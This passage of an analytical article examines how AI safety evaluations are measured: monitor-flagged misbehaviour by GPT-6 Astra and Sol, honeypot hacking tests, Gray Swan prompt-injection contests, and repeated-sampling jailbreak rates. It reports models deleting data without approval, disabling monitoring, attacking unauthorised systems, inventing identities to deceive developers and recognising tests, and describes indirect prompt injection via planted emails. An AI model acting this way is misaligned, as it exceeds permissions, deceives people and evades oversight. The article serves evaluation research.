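For that simulation, OpenAI gave the same 54,218 past tasks to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 of Astra's answers (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the 39-flag difference is at most √(34 + 73) ≈ 10.3, and smaller if some tasks produced flags for both models. The difference is therefore at least 3.8 standard errors. A similar comparison on 50,319 tasks gave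 42 flags for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, and 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference of at least 2.3 standard errors. Tasks from the same employee or codebase may resemble one another, so the true margins, measured in standard errors, are probably somewhat smaller.

These tasks are not a uniform sample of all coding work. OpenAI used only those that involved at least one tool and whose files it could reconstruct, and its employees may use Codex differently from its customers. OpenAI presents the result as a signal about risk inside the company.

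Astra also seems to recognise the simulation more often than earlier models did. Its reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The trend has continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model performs much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but shows more signs of knowing that it is being tested. If this continues, real prefixes will lose some of their advantage over staged tests.

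### No attacks on the hardest tasks

One of Astra's most striking results comes from a test set that OpenAI made as hard as it could. ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI took some of the most difficult exercises and planted a second copy of the flag in a honeypot, a nearby system that was easier to break into than the real target but that the model had no permission to attack. The idea came from an earlier security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part.

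GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and in 59.6% of cases in a slightly updated version that OpenAI ran later in September. Astra made no such attack in either version. Astra solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases, so it had many failures that might have led it to cheat.

OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke attacks on unauthorised systems, so Sol's 55.4% is not the rate at which it attacks them in normal work. Astra's zero likewise bounds its attack rate only in runs of this kind. OpenAI acknowledges this in the card, noting that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

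A model that resists the strongest temptation may still give in to weaker ones. Its resistance would carry over if temptation had a single scale and OpenAI had found the top of it, but other tests of Astra suggest otherwise. In a test of mostly low-stakes office work, where the model ran into obstacles such as a denied file permission, Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs.

The UK's AI Security Institute built a test much closer to the honeypot. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included writing malicious code for open-source projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so the institute does not know how far the result applies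 to real systems. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra made such attacks in 2 of 500 runs.

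## The prompt-injection contest and its benchmark of successful attacks

In a red-teaming contest, unlike in the tests described so far, the attackers choose the cases, and they look for whatever will make a model fail. The organisers can then collect the successful attacks into a benchmark for later models. The security company Gray Swan has run several such contests with AI developers and government institutes. In one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of all attempts against it, but it failed on 45% of the attacks in the resulting benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of attempts and on 2.5% of the benchmark attacks.

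### The contest

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material, such as an email or a web page, that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls one marketing email and uses it to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes the harmful action and its final answer gives the user no hint of it. A program checks the action, and a language model judges the answer.

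In all, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The paper's abstract rounds the attempts to 272,000, but its introduction gives "240K+". Duplicates can't explain the gap, because the higher count already excludes exact copies. The lower count may exclude a pilot round, whose four scenarios don't count towards the published rates for each model, but the researchers don't explain the difference. The choice of count has little effect on the overall success rate, which is 3.2% with the higher count and 3.6% with the lower.

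The definition of an attempt matters more. Participants could try an attack and read the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, about a quarter of the total, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate over all attempts, so unsubmitted attempts count as failures.

### Why attempts are not independent draws

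Independent draws require a population of attacks and a known chance of choosing each one. A contest has neither, because the participants invent the attacks as they go and each attempt depends on what they learned from earlier ones.

Participants learn quickly, since they see the agent's answer at once and can revise an attack as often as they like. They also copy attacks, because one that works on one model is worth trying on the other twelve. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical successful attacks that covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Removing exact duplicates misses copies that differ by even one word. For several models, successes began to come faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when participants found effective attacks and started reusing them.

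Gray Swan's previous contest, in the spring of 2025, shows how participants' learning can distort a comparison between models. OpenAI's o3 joined late, and Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, because participants had already had time to improve their attacks on other models.

Participants in the 2026 contest could also switch freely between models and scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when the agent operated a computer through screenshots, and 8.9% of the time when it called software tools. The overall attack success rate for the model therefore depends on how often participants chose each kind of scenario.

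Prizes affect which attacks participants try. The 2025 contest paid out $171,800, with rewards for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Paying for the number of successes gives participants a reason to repeat whatever works. In a later contest, which Anthropic describes in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. That rule removes the reason to repeat an attack, but it also changes the success rate. Suppose two people attack the same model in the same scenario, one succeeding in 10% of attempts and the other in 1%. If both make the same number of attempts, the overall rate is 5.5%. If the same two people each stop after one success, the better attacker makes about 10 attempts and the other about 100, so the overall rate is 2 in 110, or 1.8%.

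All this makes the contest's error bars too narrow. Dziemian and colleagues report a 4.82% success rate in tool-use scenarios, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about the width the binomial formula gives for 90,000 independent attempts. But the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of all activity, an average of nearly 4,800 attempts each. Suppose 50 equally active people made all the tool-use attempts, and their personal success rates had a standard deviation of two percentage points. The success rate in a new contest with 50 similar people would then have a standard error of about 0.29 points, four times the binomial figure of 0.07. For predicting that rate, the 90,000 attempts would be about as useful as 5,400 independent ones.

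The researchers acknowledge most of these problems but still think the differences between models are real. The contest hid the models' names and effectively randomised which one each participant saw first. Most models faced 130 to 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. This argument is reasonable for large differences, such as between success rates of 0.5% and 8.5%. It is weaker for small ones, such as between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, because a few very skilled people could have spent more time on one of the two models.

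### Nine successes per pair

To build the benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. Nine attacks for every pair of the 13 models and 41 scenarios would have given 4,797. The benchmark has only 2,679 because many pairs had fewer than nine successes and some models could not process screenshots.

The quota spreads attacks more evenly across models than the contest did. Based on the published rates, about 1,670 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 60 against Claude Opus 4.5, a ratio of 28 to 1. In the benchmark, the ratio is about 8 to 1. A successful attack on Opus had roughly a 70% chance of entering the benchmark, compared with about 20% for one on Gemini.

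| Model | Contest attempts that succeeded | Attacks supplied to the benchmark | Benchmark attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 344 | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.8% | 211 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 44 | 2.5% |

Weighting the attacks can undo the effect of the quota. If a pair had 90 successes and nine entered the benchmark, each of the nine would get a weight of 10. The weighted benchmark would represent all 8,648 successes, but not all 271,588 attempts, because failed attempts had no chance of entering. It would therefore omit any attack that failed on all 13 models but would work on a model released next year.

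Even after the quota, most of the attacks were collected against weaker models. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Amazon's two Nova models and Alibaba's Qwen3 VL) account for 45% of them, and the three Claude models together account for 13%. This mix greatly affects the scores, because attacks that beat a robust model tend to work on weaker ones, but rarely the reverse. The 44 attacks that beat Opus had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL, 1% succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none on Opus. So the attack success rate on Sonnet would be 1% in a benchmark made only of attacks that beat Qwen3 VL and at least 44% in one made only of attacks that beat Opus, although every attack in both would have worked on a leading model.

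The 2025 contest was larger, with almost 2,000 people making about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Zou and colleagues also report an average success rate of 12.7%, but they divide by user sessions, each of which can probably include several attempts. The organisers filtered the successes with a stricter judge and sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so almost every model had its full quota, and the attacks were spread much more evenly across models than in 2026.

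On that selected subset, a single attack per scenario made models fail in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. Within ten attacks, most models failed in nearly all of them. These figures count scenarios with at least one success, which rise with the number of attempts, as the next section explains. But even the single-attack figures are 6 to 18 times the contest's 3.4% success rate. The models were largely the same, and the rates differ because the organisers had removed failed attempts and any successes the stricter judge rejected.

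### An example of outcome selection

Suppose a contest produces 1,000 attacks on one model. Of these, 900 are weak and succeed 2% of the time, and the other 100 are strong and succeed 50% of the time. If the organisers run each attack once, they can expect 18 successes from the weak attacks and 50 from the strong ones, for an overall success rate of 6.8%.

The organisers keep only the 68 attacks that succeeded, so the success rate on the run used for selection is 100% by definition. When they run these attacks again on the same model, the 18 weak ones produce 0.36 successes in total on average, and the 50 strong ones produce 25. The average success rate on the retest is therefore 25.36 out of 68, or about 37%.

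The fall from 100% to 37% is regression to the mean. Results picked for being extreme tend to be less extreme the next time, because luck helped produce them. The model did not become safer between runs. The 18 weak attacks succeeded the first time by luck and mostly fail on the second run, and about half of the strong ones fail too.

The retest gives a fair estimate of how well the kept attacks work, but not of how well the original 1,000 did. If *p* is an attack's own chance of success, which varies from attack to attack, the expected retest rate is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. The selection favours each attack in proportion to *p*, and the kept attack then has to succeed again. This can also be written as

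retest rate = average of *p* + (variance of *p*) / (average of *p*)

With an average of 0.068 and a variance of 0.0207, the result is again 0.37. If all the attacks were equally strong, the variance would be zero and the retest rate would be the original 6.8%. The more the attacks differ in strength, the higher the retest rate. For attacks that had already succeeded in two runs, the success rate in a third would rise to about 49%, because almost all of them would be strong.

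When Dziemian and colleagues reran the kept attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. If every attempt against Opus had the same 0.5% chance of success, only about one in 200 of the attacks that beat it would have worked again. The contest therefore found attacks that beat Opus fairly reliably, even though nearly all attempts against it failed. The researchers ran each attack only once per model and would have preferred several runs, which would show how reliable each attack is.

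### The disadvantage of supplying the attacks

As with OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, selecting attacks by outcome also biases comparisons between models. In the example, suppose the organisers test a second model on the 68 kept attacks. This model is as vulnerable as the first, so 100 of the original 1,000 attacks succeed against it half the time and the other 900 succeed 2% of the time. However, those 100 may not be the same attacks that succeed half the time against the first model.

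| Model tested | Success rate on all 1,000 attacks | Success rate on the 68 kept attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The model used for selection, retested | 6.8% | 37% |
| Second model, half of its strong attacks the same | 6.8% | 20% |
| Second model, strong attacks unrelated | 6.8% | 6.8% |

All three rows describe equally vulnerable models, yet on the kept attacks the first looks up to five times as bad as the others.

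The published figures allow an estimate of this disadvantage for Opus. A score of 2.5% on 2,679 attacks means about 67 successes. The benchmark includes 44 attacks taken from successes against Opus in the contest, and at least half of those worked on it again, so at least 22 of the 67 successes come from 1.6% of the benchmark. Without those 44 attacks, Opus would score at most 1.7%.

For other comparisons the effect is too small to matter. For example, Gemini 3 Pro is almost certainly more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which did not take part in the contest, and 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had supplied 344 of them. Even if all 344 worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 37% of the remaining attacks must also have succeeded, more than twice the rate for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the remaining attacks may have started out as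 attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, since participants moved them between models, but they would have had to copy a lot of attacks to explain a gap that large.

Anthropic accounts for this problem when it compares models on a newer benchmark of 1,130 attacks from another Gray Swan contest, which had 28 new scenarios. In the system card for Sonnet 5, it marks the results of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable because both models were targets in that contest. Each attack in the benchmark worked on many of the target models. This should reduce the disadvantage to those two models, since such attacks depend less on the peculiarities of one model, but the attacks are also stronger than the average successful attack.

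The same card reports both a biased test and a fairer one. Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, practises on a set of older models, including Sonnet 4.6, before it attacks new ones. In coding tasks, 12.71% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.31% against Sonnet 5, a ratio of about 41. In the contest with one success per person, where people attacked both models directly, the coding rates were 3.3% and about 0.1%, a ratio of roughly 33. The tasks and attackers differ, and the contest's ratio rests on few successes. Still, the similar ratios suggest that Shade's practice on Sonnet 4.6 did not cause most of the gap in the first test.

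### GPT-6 Astra on attacks written for its predecessors

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to help with something it should refuse. Automated attackers instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models wrote the prompts, which cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Astra refuses most of them, and the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refuse fewer. OpenAI says in Astra's system card that this difference is expected because the prompts targeted earlier models, and that the older models' results don't represent ordinary use.

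Half of the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data for Astra. This avoids the bias of testing a model against an attacker it was trained on. It doesn't remove the selection effect, because the instruction to attack older models also applied to that half. A fair comparison needs attackers that attack each model from scratch. OpenAI also ran such a test, with attackers that read each model's answers and adjust over several turns. Astra again did better than earlier models, and this result is better evidence of progress than the result on the fixed set.

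In its account of Astra's development, OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of that difference is hard to interpret without knowing which models the attacks in those evaluations had already succeeded against.

Gray Swan also tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections selected from its contests in the first quarter and April of 2026. In an average scenario, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not report whether an early version of Sol took part in those contests. If it did, the comparison has the same bias as the jailbreak set. Even if it didn't, Sol may be more closely related than Astra to the GPT models that did. Zou and colleagues found in 2025 that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so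 a model related to one used for selection can have part of the same disadvantage. Astra was also tested with safeguards enabled, which may account for some of the improvement.

Sol's scores on the two sets show how much the choice of attacks matters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, reports that an attacker succeeded against Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on the set of 1,130 attacks. On the set of 1,810, the rate was 27.0%. Differences in the test set-up may explain part of this gap, but the scenarios and attacks also differ, and the success rate within 15 attempts depends on them. For the same reason, Astra's 8.5% on one set and Claude Opus 5's 2.0% on the other don't show how far apart the two models are.

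A selected set of attacks can also favour a new model if that model was trained against the attacker that produced them. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and to test them. In those tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so the attacks' success rate fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, which mainly come from people, the success rate fell by a factor of about three. One rate is per attempt and the other per 15 attempts, but training against the same attacker probably explains some of the difference.

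Makers of capability tests select questions in the same way. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in 2025. Each proposed question went to several leading models and reached human reviewers only if the models got it wrong or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than guessing. GPT-4o, one of those models, scored about 3% on the finished exam, partly because of this filter. Its few correct answers partly reflect regression to the mean. The questions were not filtered against later models, so some of those models' gain over GPT-4o comes from the selection. The exam can still show differences among the later models.

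### What the organisers use contests for

Dziemian and colleagues write that the contest can't measure how often attacks succeed in real use, because effort was uneven across models and attacks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, helped analyse the contest. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that contests show what dedicated attackers can find, especially against models that already resist known attacks, and that the data help evaluators design better tests.

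Selecting attacks by outcome is an advantage when the aim is to show that a model can fail in a particular way, because one confirmed success proves it. The proof doesn't require a defined population, independent attempts or known inclusion probabilities, and it holds even if the attacker copied the idea or failed 500 times first. All 13 models failed at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in every scenario, and Opus failed in 13 of the 37 that count towards the published results. The proof does depend on the judge being right. Dziemian and colleagues did not tune the language-model judge's threshold on the contest's data, so some of the 8,648 successes may be judging errors, but such errors are unlikely to explain attacks that work again on a second run.

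A lack of successful attacks proves much less. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or about 320 per scenario, and found no successful attack in 24 of the scenarios. This puts no upper bound on how often future attacks will succeed, because the attempts were not draws from the attacks that a future attacker will try, and somebody who finds one good attack can use it every time. If the attempts in a scenario had been 320 independent draws from those attacks, the rule of three would put an upper bound of about 0.9% on the success rate.

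The contest's success rates may not be an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to attacks in a single turn. The researchers describe them as one because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. But the rates also average over beginners, experiments and early drafts, and a real attacker can skip all of those by starting with an attack that already works. For example, Opus failed in 0.5% of contest attempts, yet at least half of the 44 attacks that beat it worked on it again.

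The organisers also want a demanding test, which a selected set provides. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in one of the company's older sets of known prompt injections, so that set could no longer show any improvement. In Anthropic's tests in the same month, a single attack from the 1,130 succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time. Differences also take far fewer attempts to detect with selected attacks than with an unselected pool, which is the argument OpenAI makes for its Production Benchmarks.

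Selected sets go out of date, though. Most models failed the 2025 contest's benchmark almost completely within ten attacks, but it soon became too easy for the strongest ones. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Single attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeded 33.6% of the time. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the 2025 benchmark because its models had scored near the best possible result for several releases. It warns that a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, since a model may resist every attack in the set and still fail against a new one.

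Gray Swan responds by repeating the contest with new scenarios and the latest models. Each edition then selects its attacks using a different group of models, which changes both the difficulty and which models are at a disadvantage. An unchanged model could therefore score 5% in one edition and 10% in the next. To measure progress, evaluators have to run the old and new models on the same edition, preferably one whose attacks were selected using neither.

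## Repeated attempts at the same harmful request

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if asked again. Some testers send each request once and report how often the model complies. Others send each request dozens or hundreds of times and count the attack as successful if any response is harmful. Both call the result an attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) show that published studies have drawn conclusions about which attack is stronger by comparing one kind of rate with the other.

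### What the rate counts

An attack success rate is usually a share of goals rather than of attacks. A goal is something the attacker wants from the model, normally written as one harmful prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the rate has a definite meaning only if the tester specifies the distribution of goals, the success criterion, the attack conditions, and a rule for combining several attempts at one goal into a single result.

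A poor list of goals can make the estimate misleading, because a model can have a high attack success rate on such a list just by being helpful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and seven were borderline.

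The simplest scoring rule allows one attempt per goal. Another common rule counts a goal as reached if at least one of *k* attempts works. Some researchers instead find the one attack wording that works on the most goals and report its success rate. Suppose one wording works on only half of 100 goals and a second works on only the other half. The best single wording has a success rate of 50%, but at least one wording works on every goal, which gives a rate of 100%. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both measures.

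Choosing the best wording on the same prompts used to calculate the published rate also introduces outcome selection. If 50 wordings each work 20% of the time, independently of one another, the highest observed rate on 100 prompts will be about 29%.

### The rates of 0.31 and 0.89

The paper's main example is a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who compared their own attack with an established one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. For the established attack, they generated one response per prompt, and the attack succeeded on 31% of prompts. For their own attack, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings for the model's random word choice, or 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model picked the most promising response to each prompt, and a judge decided whether it was harmful. By this count, their attack succeeded on 89% of prompts, and Huang and colleagues concluded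 that it was more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that having the judge look at every response, without the scoring model, makes only a modest difference. So 0.89 is roughly the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful response in 392 tries, while 0.31 is the share that produce one in a single try. The established attack had generated 500 versions of each prompt, but Huang and colleagues tested only the last. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting a prompt as a success for that attack if any of 392 versions worked.

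Readers usually can't correct such a comparison afterwards. If a study records only whether each prompt eventually succeeded, the results of the individual attempts are lost. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

### Independent attempts at one prompt

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt with probability *p* on each attempt. It passes one attempt with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the probability that it passes all *k* of them is the product of *k* such factors, (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case it fails at least once, so

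probability of a failure within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1%, this gives 63% within 100 attempts and 98% within 392. While *kp* is small, the probability is close to *kp*, so doubling the attempts almost doubles it. As *k* grows further, the probability levels off towards 100%.

The formula fits an attacker who sends the same prompt over and over to an unchanged model, because each response is then a fresh random draw. It does not fit one who learns from each refusal, as the participants in Gray Swan's contests did, because *p* then changes between attempts. It also doesn't fit a model that always chooses the likeliest next word. Such a model should repeat the same response every time, so 392 attempts are worth no more than one. (In practice, Chouldechova and colleagues saw small differences between responses even at this setting, possibly because of rounding and because they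 had split the model across several processors.)

A success rate of 0.89 within 392 attempts is compatible with any one-attempt rate from about 0.56% to 89%. The one-attempt rate would be about 0.56% if every attempt at every prompt had the same chance of success, and 89% if 89% of the prompts always succeeded and the rest never did. The established attack's 0.31 lies between these extremes, so the two published figures don't show which attack works better in one attempt.

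### Prompts that differ

It is tempting to convert a one-attempt rate into a rate within *k* attempts by putting the average *p* into the formula. This works only if every prompt has the same *p*. All four invented sets of prompts below have a one-attempt failure rate of 1%:

| How the prompts fail | Within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
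| A tenth fail 9.1% of the time, the others 0.1% | 1% | 7.0% | 19% | 67% |
| A tenth fail 10% of the time, the others never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in a hundred always fails, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Two prompts that each fail 1% of the time each have a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. If one prompt's failure rate rises to 2% and the other's falls to zero, the average stays at 1%, but the chance of a failure within 100 attempts rises to 87% for the first and falls to zero for the second. This chance rises most steeply with the failure rate per attempt, *p*, when *p* is near zero, so lowering *p* reduces the chance more than raising it by the same amount increases it. Any variation in *p* between prompts therefore lowers the average chance below the one calculated from the average *p*.

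The error can be large in real tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol on the 1,130 Gray Swan attacks, the single-attempt rate was 3.1%. From this, the formula predicts a rate of 38% within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) examined this effect in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using data on 159 harmful prompts and 128 mathematics problems. For any single prompt, each further attempt cuts the chance of having had no success by the same factor, as the formula predicts. Averaged over the prompts, that chance usually falls much more slowly, in inverse proportion to a power of *k*. If the power is one half, for example, halving the share of prompts without a success takes four times as many attempts. The average falls more slowly because early attempts succeed on the easy prompts, and the remaining prompts have a very small *p*.

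Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power depends on how many prompts have a *p* close to zero. Llama 3 8B, the exception in their data, fits this account. Every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the average, which rose faster than for the other models.

Evaluators can use this pattern to forecast what a more persistent attacker would achieve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* varies between prompts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, describes how thinly the prompts are spread near zero. After *n* attempts per prompt, they estimate α and forecast the result of *N* attempts:

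share without a success after *N* = share without a success after *n* × (*n*/*N*)^α

If 40% of prompts have had no success after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 16% will still have had none after 1,000. If all prompts were equally hard, the forecast would be 0.01%. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 per prompt were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The forecast is most fragile for prompts with no success in the first 100 attempts, because the data contain almost no information about their *p* and the estimate depends on the beta curve.

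Rankings can also change with *k*. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another with one attempt but better with 15. This can happen when one attack works reliably on a few prompts and the other works occasionally on all of them. An attack that always succeeds on 30% of prompts and never on the rest still has a success rate of 30% after 15 attempts, whereas one that succeeds 5% of the time on every prompt goes from 5% to 54%.

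In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on the open model Vicuna reversed when they changed the limits on responses per request. The first attack led by 32 percentage points when it was allowed up to 25 responses and the second was allowed only one. It trailed by 50 points when both were allowed up to five. The researchers also changed how the first attack arranged its attempts, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

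Feng and colleagues argue that a rate at large *k* is the better measure of real risk, because attackers can automate their attempts. This is reasonable if attempts are cheap, nobody blocks the attacker's account, and the attacker can recognise the one useful response among hundreds. But a large *k* hides differences between models. If one model fails on 1% of attempts at every prompt and another fails on 0.1%, their rates within ten attempts are 9.6% and 1.0%, but both exceed 99% within 5,000. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, therefore advises evaluators to state the combining rule with every rate and suggests reporting the distribution of *p* across prompts, which determines the rate for any number of independent attempts.

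### Plain resampling as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack by Huang and colleagues to separate the effect of the 49 settings from the effect of making many attempts. They used the same 100 prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except when word choice was extremely random. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as randomness increased.

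More randomness hardly changed the average chance of success, but it lowered *p* for many prompts and raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. Suppose that at low randomness 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do. At higher randomness, the 20 succeed 80% of the time and the 80 succeed 5% of the time. The success rate for one attempt is 20% in both cases, but the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 49 attempts rises from 20% to about 94%.

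The researchers then sent the 160 prompts from Chu and colleagues' study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with no attack applied. The judge found at least one harmful response for 83% of the prompts. In Chu and colleagues' study, a single attempt with the unaltered prompts had succeeded on 31% (unrelated to the 0.31 above). The strongest of that study's 17 attacks had reached 88% on the same model within about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

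Some of the 160 prompts are harmless, and 50 responses give the judge 50 chances to mistake a harmless response for a harmful one. The 83% therefore should not be taken as the share of dangerous requests that the model will eventually answer. The researchers also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 2.0, twice the highest value Huang and colleagues used. They used a different judge from the original study too, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, the result is good evidence that a study reporting success within 50 attempts should first show that its attack beats 50 plain repetitions of the request.

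Repetition also matters at ordinary settings. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a widely used program for running open models. With one response per request, a language-model judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found successes for 25 of the 50, while a cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successes. Even by the stricter count, finding no successes on single attempts did not guarantee safety. If every request had a *p* of 0.7%, about half would succeed at least once in 100 attempts, but trying each of the 50 once would produce no successes about 70% of the time.

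### The same prompts 5 and 150 times

In the largest of these experiments, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) used 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark built on risk categories from regulations and company policies. They drew five responses to each prompt from two small open models, and then 150 new responses to each prompt in a separate run.

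| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses that failed, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of responses that failed, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with a failure, 5 per prompt | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with a failure, 150 per prompt | 1,554 | 290 |

The share of failed responses stayed the same because every prompt had the same number of attempts, which makes the expected share equal to the average *p* over the prompts, whatever that number is. The expected number of prompts with at least one failure can only grow with more attempts. Of the 4,923 prompts on which Qwen had passed all five attempts, it failed at least once on 790 in the 150 attempts.

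These counts also show how much the prompts differ. In 150 attempts each, 73% of the prompts never made Qwen fail, and the other 27% made it fail in about 28% of attempts on average. If every prompt had made Qwen fail 7.5% of the time, about 1,840 of the 5,694 prompts would have produced a failure within five attempts, and practically all of them within 150.

Some of the 790 may be errors by the judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of a sample of responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, then over 150 attempts it would flag 14% of the prompts that never produce a harmful response. The test will also have missed prompts with a very small *p*. A prompt that produces a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts has only a 1.5% chance of producing one in 150.

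The 854,100 Qwen responses make the failure rate look more precise than it is. For an average over a wider population, from which the 5,694 prompts are independent draws, the variance of the estimate is

( variance of *p* between prompts + average of *p*(1 − *p*) / *k* ) / number of prompts

More attempts per prompt reduce only the part of the variance that is divided by *k*, the number of attempts per prompt. The binomial formula, which treats all the responses as independent, gives a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, but accounting for differences between prompts raises it to at least 0.16 points. Going from 5 to 150 responses per prompt reduces the standard error by less than a quarter, so a tester who wants a more precise average should add prompts instead.

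Additional attempts are more useful for finding prompts that can fail, especially if the tester can guess which prompts to retry. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the results of the five-response run and the content of the prompts, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed. For Qwen, the top tenth contained 201 of the 790 prompts that later failed, about two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed did nearly as well. The failure rate in the top tenth should not be taken as the rate for the whole benchmark.

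### Stopping at the first failure

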